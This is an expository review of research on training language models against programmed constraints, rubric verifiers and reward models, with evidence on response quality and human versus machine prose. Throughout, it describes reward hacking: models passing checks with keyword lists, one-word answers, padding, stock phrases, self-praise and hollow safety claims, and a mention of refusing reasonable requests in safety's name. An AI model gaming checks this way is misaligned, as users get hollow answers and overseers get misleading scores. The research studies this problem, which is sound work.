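Models from different developers also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity between answers from different models, measured with embeddings, ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. When describing a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases, including "with bold, eye-catching".

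Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still had similarity scores above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, and without them nobody can tell how much more alike the models' answers are than people's would be.

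Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. Another model, Claude Fable 5, labelled the comparisons, and 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so the figure isn't typical, but it shows that models from three companies can share a strong default.

A check used by one developer can't explain a default that several developers' models share. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models' data sources overlap or that their training data contains text written by other models, but they say the causes remain unclear because companies don't publish the details of their training. Similar tastes among raters could also explain it. These explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them.

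## What happens when the check is a programmed rule?

Programmed rules make it easier to study the gap between passing a check and answering well, because there is seldom any doubt about whether a text passed. For example, a program can test whether a note contains the word "shelf" five times by counting. If quality falls while the pass rate rises, errors in the check are unlikely to be the reason.

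### IFEval and IFBench

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, chose programmed rules because they give a definite result. They considered human ratings slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and thought a weak model could be a misleading judge. Their test, IFEval, leaves out instructions with an unclear standard, such as "write with a funny tone". It uses 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Each of its 541 prompts combines a task with one or more of these constraints.

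Even such rules can reject an answer that follows the instruction. If an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake", a simple program rejects one that puts the sentence in bold, because the bold formatting adds asterisks. IFEval therefore has a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also checks versions of the answer with the asterisks, first line and last line removed, in every combination, and accepts the answer if any version passes. When the score counts whole prompts, an answer must meet every constraint in the prompt.

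By 2025, models with only two billion parameters could score above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues concluded in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraints. They built IFBench with 58 new constraints and 300 prompts, most of which add a constraint to a real user's request. Some constraints are ordinary, such as a word limit. Others are closer to word games, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, and Pyatkin and colleagues admit that some may seem contrived.

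In training, the same programs supply the reward. Pyatkin and colleagues use a weighted sum of the constraints met instead of the plain share, so some constraints can count more than others.

### The warnings of 2025

Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), against such rules, starting from a version already trained with DPO. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. They then removed the constraints from the prompts and asked GPT-4.1 to rate how well each answer handled the remaining request. GPT-4.1 rated the starting model higher on both tests.

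Another of their results suggests that the damage extends to ordinary requests. AlpacaEval 2 uses prompts that reflect real use. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how a language model chooses between each answer and one from GPT-4 Turbo, with an adjustment for length. Training on the rules lowered the model's win rate from 33.5% to 21.3%. Scores for school maths and general knowledge fell by only one or two points, so the model seems to have kept most of its abilities while becoming worse at answering open requests.

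In one example from the paper, the task was to find the best price cut at a flower shop in an answer of at least 972 words that included several specified keywords. The overtrained model repeated the keywords in bold instead of working out the price.

In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) sorted such answers into four patterns. A model may copy a placeholder such as "[name]", fill a list with dummy entries, repeat something trivial such as "p p p" to reach a required count, or copy section markers without writing the sections. They credit the Tülu 3 project with first studying the problem. To detect these shortcuts, they wrote trap prompts that invite them, and kept the prompts out of training so that the model couldn't learn to avoid detection. Without their remedy, an added check on the user's intent, the model took a shortcut on 14.5% of the trap prompts. Their training reward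 also included criteria that a model applied, so the programmed rules may not be the only cause of that rate.

### Frontier models under constraints

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues reported a similar pattern in frontier models on IFBench. They measured constraint satisfaction as the percentage of prompts that passed on the loose score. They measured response quality as a rating from 1 to 10 for how well the answer dealt with the request alone, averaged over three model judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

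Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. Yoon and colleagues tested the models with and without the constraints, and all of them scored well on the requests alone, so the lower quality wasn't due to being worse at answering the requests. Adding constraints lowered every model's quality score, and the largest drops were among the models that satisfied the most constraints. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro example, where the model had to include exactly five numbers and wrote little else, quality fell from 9.33 to 2.00.

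The rating method could produce part of this relationship. The judges saw the request but not the constraint, so an answer that followed an odd constraint could look strange to them. Suppose every model's answers score 9 when they ignore the constraint and 6 when they follow it. A model that follows 30% of constraints would average 8.1, and one that follows 80% would average 6.6, even if both answered as well as the constraints allowed.

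A few IFBench constraints tell the model not to answer the request. One reads "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests", and a model that complies should get a low quality score. Pyatkin and colleagues checked samples by hand to avoid prompts where the request and the constraint conflict, but their published list still includes this constraint. Such a conflict doesn't explain the DeepSeek answer's low quality, since a full explanation can easily contain five numbers.

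Yoon and colleagues also note that models trained with reinforcement learning for instruction following, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, tend to satisfy constraints at a high rate but produce low-quality output. But those models differ from the others in many ways, so comparing them can't show that the training caused this pattern.

### The same model before and after training

Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of saved Olmo 3 versions, each consisting of a DPO model and the model that reinforcement learning produced from it. After reinforcement learning, constraint satisfaction rose and response quality fell in all three pairs.

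Ai2's model page *Olmo 3 7B Instruct DPO* shows a small change in the same direction. From the DPO version to the final model, the IFBench score rose from 29.3 to 32.3, while the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 43.3% to 40.9%. But the rules were only part of the training. When Ai2 extended the reinforcement learning of its 32B Think model, scores rose in maths, reasoning and coding as well as on IFBench. Any of the other tasks in that mixture could have changed how the models answer, so the Olmo comparisons are consistent with the diagnosis but don't isolate the cause.

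Yoon and colleagues therefore trained models on the rules alone, using GRPO and 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. The five settings were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a thinking mode in which the model reasons before answering, and the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B. On IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with a drop in every setting. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge this time.

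The judge again didn't see the constraints, so some of that fall could be a normal effect of following them. The most useful evidence comes from prompts where the answers passed both before and after training. Quality still fell by an average of 1.26 points on those prompts, compared with 2.05 on prompts where the answers went from failing to passing.

For one prompt, the model had to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before training on the rules, it gave a three-sentence explanation that passed the check and scored 7 out of 10. After training, it answered "config", which also passed but scored 1.

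Both answers meet the constraint, so that rule alone gives training no reason to prefer the shorter one. Training probably favours short answers because they pass more reliably. A single word can't break a limit on repetition, but a longer explanation sometimes will. Yoon and colleagues' other measurements fit this explanation. For Qwen3-1.7B without thinking, average length fell from 485 tokens to 152. Across the settings, the starting models did worst on constraints on individual words. These constraints produced the largest gain in constraint satisfaction and the largest loss of quality, along with much shorter answers.

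The harm was less uniform on three other benchmarks, which score answers against rubrics covering both the request and its conditions. Together, the rubrics provide nine measures. The table shows how many of the nine improved after training on the rules and gives the scores for one of them, utility, which covers usefulness and factual accuracy.

| Setting | Measures improved, out of nine | Utility before | Utility after |
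|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 51.1 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 3 | 54.9 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 60.3 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 6 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 2 | 58.9 | 50.0 |

Both thinking settings lost less utility than the same model without thinking, and Qwen3-4B's utility barely changed with thinking. Reasoning before answering may help a model find a way to satisfy both the request and the rule. But the thinking runs also used a higher learning rate and allowed longer outputs, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning made the difference. All five models are also far smaller than frontier models.

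Other studies disagree about whether rules alone make a poor reward. *Precision over Diversity* (2026) reports that models trained only on constraints that code can check consistently outperformed models trained on a mixture that included softer constraints. It attributes the result to the model judge, which missed many bad answers, allowing severe reward hacking. In *VerIF* (2025), combining code checks with a model judge gave a score of 72 on CFBench, another instruction-following test, compared with 59 for code checks alone. The quality of the model judge may explain part of the disagreement. Neither result contradicts the fall in response quality, because a model can follow instructions better than other models and still answer less fully than it did before training.

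### What the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the damage with Bayes' rule. A good answer should be probable given both the request and the constraint. Writing P for probability and a vertical bar for "given", the rule divides that probability into three parts:

P(answer | request, constraint) = P(constraint | request, answer) × P(answer | request) / P(constraint | request)

The first part concerns whether the answer meets the constraint, and the programmed check stands in for it. The second part is how probable the answer would be if the user had made the request without the constraint, and nothing in the rule reward corresponds to it. The last part is the same for every possible answer, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

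Suppose the food bank asks for a note that contains "shelf" exactly five times. One answer explains where to put the tins and uses the word naturally. Another, of the same length, is a list of keywords that includes "shelf" five times. Both get full marks under the rule. Without the constraint, the explanation would be far more probable than the list, and the omitted part of the formula would favour it.

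Yoon and colleagues measured the omitted part by using the starting model to calculate the average log probability per token of each answer, given the request alone. For Qwen3-1.7B without thinking, training on the rules lowered this average from −1.50 to −5.91, so the geometric mean token probability fell from about 22% to 0.3%. The average also fell for the Olmo 3 models after reinforcement learning.

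The argument explains the pattern well, but Bayes' rule uses the probability of the whole answer rather than the average log probability per token. The whole answer's probability shrinks with every added token. A one-token answer with a log probability of −6 is therefore more probable than a 50-token explanation that averages −1 per token, because the explanation's total is −50. Applied literally, the formula could favour "config". Averaging avoids this bias towards short answers, but it is a practical choice that doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

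Training also takes some account of the request, because the drift penalty compares the new model with the starting model, which is given the request as well as the constraint. But the penalty was weak in these experiments, with β at 0.001. By the formula for the optimum of reward training, meeting one more constraint out of five would then multiply an answer's relative probability by about 10⁸⁷. With β at 0.05, the factor would be only 55. When Yoon and colleagues tried that setting on Qwen3-1.7B, response quality stayed at 3.98, the same as before training, mainly because the stronger penalty prevented most of the learning. Constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00.

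A probable answer is also not necessarily a good one. When Yoon and colleagues added a bonus for answers that were probable given the request, the model learned to produce long, repetitive text. Its answers became more probable than the starting model's, but their average length rose to 1,677 tokens and their quality fell to 1.91. The share of two-token sequences that were unique dropped from 0.713 to 0.177. The remedy the researchers propose, CALIF, limits the bonus for this reason.

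A response's probability given the request is close to the typicality that Zhang and colleagues found in human ratings, and a stock food-bank note would probably score well on it. Restoring this missing part might stop a model from answering "config", but it could also make the most familiar version of a full answer more common.

### Hollow answers and formulaic ones

Most of the failures in these studies are hollow text. The judges rated one answer at a time, giving each a single score that combined helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. Creativity is closest to what formulaic text lacks, but its effect on the score can't be separated from the rest.

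Hollow answers can become formulaic too. The four patterns that Guo and colleagues describe are regular enough for a program to recognise, and a model that responds to every request by listing keywords is repeating itself. Yoon and colleagues didn't measure how similar the rule-trained models' answers were to one another, so their results can't show whether training on rules made the models more formulaic.

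Evidence from Olmo 3 suggests that answers can get worse without becoming much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning stage changed variety only slightly in the Think and Instruct lines, while Yoon and colleagues found lower response quality after the same stage. The two teams used different prompts, and neither isolated the effect of the programmed rules.

Neither Pyatkin and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues asked people to rate the rule-trained models' answers. Model judges may be unreliable here, and *IF-RewardBench*, by Wen, Niu and colleagues, describes their reliability on instruction following as underexplored. The answer "config" clearly doesn't explain a function. Human ratings would matter more in less obvious cases, where an answer follows the rule and covers most of the request but loses a point or two from a model judge.

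## What happens when the check is a rubric or a trained scorer?

A rubric score can be wrong because the list of criteria is flawed or because the model that checks each criterion (the verifier) makes a mistake. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published experiments that separate the verifier's errors from gaps in the rubric. Every criterion in their training data has a positive weight, so the reward is the weight of the criteria the verifier marks as met, divided by the total weight.

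This kind of training is probably no longer confined to research. Shan and Shao cite technical reports suggesting that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 use rubric-like criteria to train models or prepare data, though the developers only partly document this.

### A verifier that gives too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. They trained on each set twice, changing only the verifier, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak one and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. A panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

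On answers from the starting model, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it erred mostly by giving credit the panel withheld. In science it did this on 19.8% of criteria, and it withheld credit the panel gave on 4.4%.

To measure how much training exploits such errors, the researchers tested the model on the same 300 prompts every 25 training steps. They counted a criterion as newly credited if the training verifier marked it as met in one test but not in the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. For example, if the verifier newly credits four criteria worth 5, 3, 1 and 1 points, and all three judges reject the 3-point criterion and one of the 1-point criteria, the rate is 4/10, or 40%.

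Under the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Two larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise as the small one when trained on the medical prompts under the weak verifier.

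The rate is a share of new credits, so it rises when false credits become more common or when real improvements run out. A rising rate therefore doesn't mean that the answers kept getting worse. The panel's score for the medical model trained under the weak verifier rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak verifier's own score kept rising. Training against the weak verifier therefore improved the answers for only about the first half of the run.

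Scores followed a similar pattern on HealthBench, a separate test made up of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The score of the model trained under the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained under the strong verifier ended at 0.316.

The researchers also sorted all 53,447 false credits from the four runs by cause. GPT-5.4 described each failure in one sentence, and a smaller model assigned the sentence to a category. Three kinds of error were about equally common, and the food bank can supply an invented example of each:

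- **Part of a requirement (36.0%).** The criterion asks the note to state that older tins go out first and to explain why. The note gives only the reason, and the verifier credits the whole criterion.
- **Something implied (34.6%).** The criterion asks for a statement that older tins go out first. The note only mentions that "nothing goes to waste", and the verifier infers the rest.
- **A loose match (29.4%).** The criterion asks for an instruction to hand undated tins to the shift leader. The note tells volunteers to ask the shift leader if they have questions, which is close in topic but doesn't tell them what to do with the tin.

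The weak verifier gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and stayed stable across subjects and stages of training. The most common error was crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, even though the grading instructions explicitly forbade this. Clearer instructions may therefore not be enough to prevent it.

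All of this treats the panel as the better judge, so its agreement with people matters. Medical and science experts had marked about 3,200 pairs of answers and criteria in each field as pass or fail. On a scale where 100 means matching every mark, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. These scores support ranking GPT-OSS-120B as the stronger verifier, but GPT-4o-mini was only four to six points behind. The experts marked answers from GPT-4 models under other rubrics, not the trained models' answers, so some of the credits that the panel counts as exploitation might have satisfied an expert.

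### A rubric that leaves something out

To test for gaps in the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained under the strong verifier with the starting model's answers on 500 prompts. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

With ties excluded, the reported counts give slightly higher figures, 86.3% and 82.2%. On 304 of the 432 prompts without ties, the majority preferred the trained model when judging with the rubric but preferred the starting model when judging without it.

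For the comparison without the rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

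Only completeness improved during this training, while the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, so the answers were clearly bloated.

The judges without the rubric still had criteria. Their instructions named five qualities, including conciseness, along with a rule that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The trained model's answers were rather like that long list, so more neutral instructions might have produced a smaller majority for the starting model.

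The fall in factual correctness also needs careful interpretation, because the scale is based on the number of errors. An answer with five or more false claims gets the lowest rating, however many true claims it contains. When the researchers extracted the claims from each answer, they found that answers meeting more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The trained model may therefore have been rated lower because it made more claims, each about as reliable as before. A patient who acts on its answer would still be exposed to more errors, but the remedy would be a shorter answer, not necessarily a better-informed model.

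Improving the verifier reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. GPT-5.4 compared each of the four trained models with the starting model, without using the rubrics, and preferred the starting model overall in all four cases. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training under the weak verifier and by 0.95 after training under the strong one. In science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31. The science model trained under the strong verifier still won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the starting model.

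Mahmoud and colleagues trace what remains to the contents of the rubrics. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what each one checks. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and nearly half of all weight went to stating particular facts. Criteria that forbid something or check whether the content is true carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met in the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rubrics weighted this way encourage longer answers.

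The evidence for this explanation is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. As training went on, answers to the same prompt that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), but there was no such link for the other criteria. The researchers didn't test the cause directly by training a second model on rubrics that put more weight on errors and padding. They also ran each configuration only once, so they can't show how much the results vary between runs.

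The HealthBench results fit the explanation less well than they seem to. The trained model's overall rating without the rubric fell by only 0.24 there, which the paper describes as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, where 76.1% of the weight is on inclusion. But this was the same model, trained on the original rubrics, and judges who don't see a rubric can't respond to its balance. The smaller drop more probably comes from the HealthBench prompts, on which the model's answers grew to 1.7 times their original length instead of nearly three times.

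### From additions to templates

Mahmoud and colleagues' breakdown suggests how a rubric could lead a model to write answers that follow a template, though they didn't measure how similar the trained model's answers were. During training, the model sees the question but never the rubric, so it can't know which facts will earn points. When the researchers gave the untrained model the medical criteria as instructions, it scored 0.75, far higher than training achieved without them. The model could already meet most of the criteria when it was given them, but during training it had to guess what they were.

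Under those conditions, the best guess is something that earns points on many questions. A safety disclaimer suits almost any medical question, and the model met 60.4% of the disclaimer criteria after training, up from 25.6%, the largest rise for any group of criteria. For criteria that required particular facts, which change with each question, the share met rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

Shan and Shao describe three ways a model can meet a rubric's wording while missing its intent. It can pad an answer to look complete, serve one criterion at the expense of another (for example, by refusing reasonable requests in the name of safety), or repeat the rubric's vocabulary, as in "I have ensured safety", without doing what the words describe. They present this list as their own synthesis of earlier work, so it doesn't show how common each behavior is. The third would be the easiest to turn into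 a template, because the same sentence could go at the end of every answer.

### When exploitation begins

In ordinary training, a model judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows in advance which one the trained model will find. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a test bed from June 2026, called CHERRL, that plants a known bias instead. One judge scores the answer against the rubric in the usual way, and a second checks for a single feature that has nothing to do with the task. The training reward is

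ordinary score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

The planted features resemble the stock phrases and layouts of formulaic text. Depending on the run, the second judge rewarded a set word or phrase, a warm closing line, praise of the answer itself, or a three-part layout. Two runs rewarded set wording. In one, the model learned to overuse "empower", and in the other it learned to end by inviting users to "feel free" to ask more.

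The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two collections, instruction-following tasks and HealthBench conversations. Qwen3.5-27B did all the judging. They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the training reward had clearly diverged from the ordinary score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. Because any cut-off for "clearly" and "common" is arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations of cut-offs and kept the step that came up most often.

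Exploitation began in six of the eight runs:

| Planted feature | Tasks | First step of exploitation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing | Health | 68 | 1.02 |
| Set phrase | Health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Set word | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part layout | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a good answer contains the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does, calculated from answers in the first 60 steps, before exploitation had begun in any run. A value of 1 means no association. If 30% of good answers and 45% of poor ones contained the feature, the ratio would be about 0.52, close to the values for self-praise.

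In the three cases where the model discovered the bias earliest, the ratios were near 1, so the rewarded features were about as common in poor answers as in good ones. A stock phrase can apparently spread early without any link to quality, as long as it doesn't interfere with a good answer. Self-praise did seem to interfere at first, and the model took several times as long to exploit the reward for it. This reading differs slightly from the researchers' conclusion that a model discovers a bias sooner when the rewarded feature goes along with good answers.

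How fast a habit spread after that depended on how easy it was to write. In five of the six runs, its frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps, with the three-part layout the only exception. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it managed the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The two runs without exploitation rewarded a warm closing in the instruction tasks and a special layout in the health tasks. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model has already tried, and the researchers suspect that both features were too rare in those tasks for the model to discover in the time available.

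Six runs of one small model can't establish a general law, and the step numbers depend on the set-up. The half-point bonus was large and perfectly consistent, whereas real biases are usually weaker and mixed together. In a smaller set of runs, the researchers varied the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0. A larger bonus sped up discovery, but features with lower odds ratios still took longer to emerge.

Models trained with a planted habit also scored lower on benchmarks than models trained without one. On IFBench, ordinary training on the instruction tasks raised the strict score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with a planted feature lowered it to between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, ordinary training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The model rewarded for self-praise fell to 36.1, but those rewarded for a set phrase or a warm closing finished slightly above their starting score. A habit can therefore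 spread through a model's answers even as the model's benchmark score rises.

Some of the habits barely showed up in scores on Arena-Hard, another test, which uses a model judge to compare pairs of answers to general requests. The model that had learned to praise itself on the instruction tasks scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training and 8.5 after ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the judge may also have favored what the model had learned.

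To see whether people could recognise the planted habits, five of the researchers read 120 answers without knowing which stage of training each came from, and marked the habit as absent, emerging or dominant. Any two of them gave the same mark about 85% of the time. The copy-editors in the study of slop by Shaib and colleagues agreed at a rate close to chance, but they were judging whether a text was bad. Readers seem able to recognise a particular habit reliably once they have a definition of it, though this doesn't show whether they mind it.

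### A reward model that favoured length

The best evidence from human ratings on this kind of training comes from Li and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against four scorers in turn. Two were the overlap metrics ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The third was GRM-Llama-3B, a general reward model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The fourth was PrefBERT, their own small scorer, which was trained on about 19,000 answers with quality ratings and compares each new answer with a reference. They also fine-tuned one model directly on the reference answers.

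GPT-4 rated answers to the full test set from 1 to 5. For the human ratings, the researchers drew 150 prompts at random, 50 from each of three collections. Four annotators, all authors on the paper, rated and ranked the answers without seeing the model names.

| Training | GPT-4's mean rating | Human mean rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
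| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| Reference answers | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

GPT-4 gave the model trained on the general reward model the highest mean score of any trained model, narrowly ahead of PrefBERT's, but people gave it the second lowest. During training, its rewards rose with the length of its answers, and by step 60 it was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. Its test answers averaged 710 words, which is close to that limit. If the limit also applied in testing, many answers probably stopped mid-sentence, which would explain why the annotators found them incomplete as well as verbose.

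GPT-4 gave its high rating even though its instructions were to judge conciseness, among other criteria, and to be as harsh as possible. The panel in the rubric experiments marked long answers down heavily, but those judges were three years newer, compared two answers side by side and were specifically warned about long lists with errors. Any of these differences could explain the opposite result. How a model judge rates bloated text seems to depend a good deal on the model and the wording of the question.

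The human ratings have weaknesses too. The annotators had designed PrefBERT, and although the model names were hidden, a 710-word answer would still have stood out among others of about 200 words. The paper reports no measure of how well the annotators agreed. Its text also conflicts with its table of human win rates. The text places the model trained on the general reward model second to last, but the table's overall column gives it 14.76% and the starting model 12.62%. PrefBERT's overall mean of 3.36 can't be a correct average either, because its means in the three collections are all between 3.5 and 3.6.

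People rated the long answers lower in every collection, so that finding is more secure than those totals. On the Reddit questions, the starting model averaged 3.31 and the model trained on the general reward model averaged 2.30. The gap was 0.8 in the second collection and 0.45 in the third. But people evidently welcomed some of the length in the third collection, which consists of general instructions, because they gave a 4 or 5 to 47.5% of the long answers, compared with 30% of the starting model's.

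PrefBERT shows that a trained scorer can improve a model in the judgment of at least these people. But the trained model they liked best had picked up its own formula. The paper prints the openings of five of its answers, on subjects from electric cars to the Big Bang, and all five begin with "Certainly!" followed by a phrase built on an "-ing" verb, such as "Highlighting the new functions". One then introduces a breakdown that "meticulously follows the request, ensuring clarity, organization, depth, and insight", which echoes the list of desired qualities in the training prompt.

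The paper's commentary praises this style for its polish. The paper measures repetition as the percentage of two-word sequences that recur, which was 4.34% for the PrefBERT model and 4.69% for the starting model, but this measure wouldn't detect the formula. The five printed examples are too few to show how often the opening occurs across the test set.

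## Do people judge such text worse, and which people?

Whether people prefer human or machine prose depends partly on who they are. In one large blinded study, readers with graduate training in creative writing chose human text almost three times as often as machine text, while other college graduates slightly preferred the machine text.

Most studies of this kind compare machine text with human text, but developers need to know how a fine-tuned model compares with its starting model. Comparisons with human text don't show this because the results also depend on how skilled the human writers are. A model can improve a great deal and still lose to a good novelist.

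### The same excerpts, two groups of readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts from the author, a description of the style and an outline of the passage's content.

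Three MFA-trained readers and 19 college-educated general readers judged each of 150 pairs of excerpts, one written by a human and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. They chose the excerpt that was better written. In a separate task, they also saw the original author's text and chose the excerpt closer to that author's style.

The results are odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and each ratio here is the odds that a reader chose the machine excerpt divided by the odds that a reader chose the human one. If readers choose the machine excerpt 26.5% of the time, its odds are 0.36, the human excerpt's odds are 2.77, and the ratio is 0.13. The table also shows roughly how often readers chose the machine excerpt, as implied by each ratio.

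| Readers | Better written | Closer to the author's style |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 0.13 (27% machine) | 0.16 (29% machine) |
| General | 1.82 (57% machine) | 1.06 (51% machine) |

The disagreement looks less extreme in shares than in ratios. Experts chose the machine text more than a quarter of the time, and general readers mildly preferred it. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind New York Times quiz from 2026 in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred machine text.

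Both groups read the same pairs, so differences between the texts can't explain why the groups disagreed. The experts' preference is harder to interpret, because the experts also wrote the human excerpts. Nobody judged their own work, but people from similar programmes may share tastes that other good readers don't. The three models are about two years old, and either group might judge newer models' writing differently.

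All readers had to explain their choices, and the experts sometimes cited familiar faults. In one pair of passages, about a man who comes out to his family by email, all three experts preferred the human version to GPT-4o's. They complained of overwrought comparisons, clichés and an ending that repeated what the passage had already made clear. GPT-4o had compared the man's subject lines to tarot cards and the weeks that followed to an overcooked spaghetti noodle, then closed by explaining the anticlimax it had just described.

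### How much clichés explain

To study what put the experts off, Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be machine-written. In the ordinary-prompting condition, experts chose excerpts with higher Pangram scores less often. But Pangram flagged 97% of the machine excerpts in that condition and gave most human ones a score of zero, so the score is almost a label for who wrote the text. Its correlation with the experts' choices therefore mostly reflects their preference for human writing.

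The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link between two things operates through a third. One possible third factor was cliché density, the percentage of an excerpt's words that belong to clichés. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés, and two of the paper's authors reviewed them separately. A phrase counted only if both accepted it.

The calculation multiplies the strength of the link between Pangram's score and clichés by the strength of the link between clichés and readers' choices when the score is held constant. It then divides the product by the total link between score and choice. For example, if the two strengths were both 0.4 and the total were 1, clichés would account for 16% of the total link. In the study, they account for 16.4%. Adding two more features of the text raises the share to 25.4%, leaving about three-quarters of the experts'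 penalty unexplained.

Such an analysis can show that the data fit an explanation and roughly how much of the link it could account for, but not that clichés caused the experts to reject a text. An excerpt full of clichés may also contain mixed metaphors or an explanation of its own ending, and some of the effect of those faults would then be attributed to clichés. The estimate could also be too low, because the strict definition of a cliché excludes stale phrases that only one author recognised. The researchers class the analysis as exploratory. A direct test would replace the clichés in the machine excerpts, leave everything else unchanged, and ask new experts to compare the two versions.

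### Different opponents and different questions

Other studies reach different results, partly because they compare machines with different human writers. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 18 trained annotators 100 pairs of narratives, each pairing one written by a person with one written by a machine. At least two annotators read each pair and chose the more creative narrative. The human narrative won in 88 pairs.

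The narratives were film plots, and the human ones summarised existing films, so their originality may come more from the screenwriters than from the people who wrote the summaries. The annotators also judged creativity rather than prose, and a clumsy summary can still describe an original plot.

Even so, some of the machine plots' weaknesses were formulaic. In the wider collection from which the pairs came, machine plots reached their late turning points earlier than human ones. They also repeatedly used the same sentence pattern for a change of fortune, in which someone's life or journey "takes a turn when" something happens. At least one frequent grammatical template appeared in 96.7% of the machine plots and 77.3% of the human ones. The machine plots were more templated and annotators judged them less creative, but nobody tested whether the templates influenced the annotators' choice.

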